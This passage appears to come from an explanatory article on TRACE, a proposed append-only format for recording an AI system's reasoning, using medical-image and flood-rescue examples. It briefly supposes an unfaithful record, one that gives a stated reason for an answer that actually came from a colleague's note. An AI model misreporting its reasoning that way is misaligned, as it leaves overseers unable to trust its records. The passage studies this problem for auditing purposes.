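A rater might pass CARE's shorter trace for the same image without noticing the missing comparison. The extra field requires that comparison, but it helps only if whoever writes the record thinks of the scar.

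Chang and Chang illustrate the procedure with a hypothetical flood rescue. A model predicts with high confidence that a plan will succeed, but its own scores show that the situation is unfamiliar and the prediction has little support. The system puts the plan on hold and requests a drone observation. It then adds a correction to the record without erasing the original entry, and approves a different route. Chang and Chang leave testing the full procedure to future work.

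The TRACE paper also states that TRACE is not a general measure of reasoning quality. Its scores measure how far a record complies with a declared set of rules, and the paper expresses doubt that any single objective score for reasoning exists. A record could therefore be complete and still contain a false statement about the left angle. It could also be unfaithful, if it gives the blunt angle as the reason for an answer that came from a colleague's note. Raters or other evidence would still be needed to determine whether the recorded reasoning is sound.

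The format would mainly improve traceability. Because corrections do not erase earlier entries, an investigator could see the system's claims at the time and what it had recorded as missing. Chang and Chang compare the record to a flight recorder, which helps investigators analyse a crash but does not fly the aircraft. Flight recorders contribute to accountability because investigators can recover them and question the airline and the manufacturer. A hospital that adopted TRACE would have to decide who may read the records, who must answer questions about them, and who can switch the system off.
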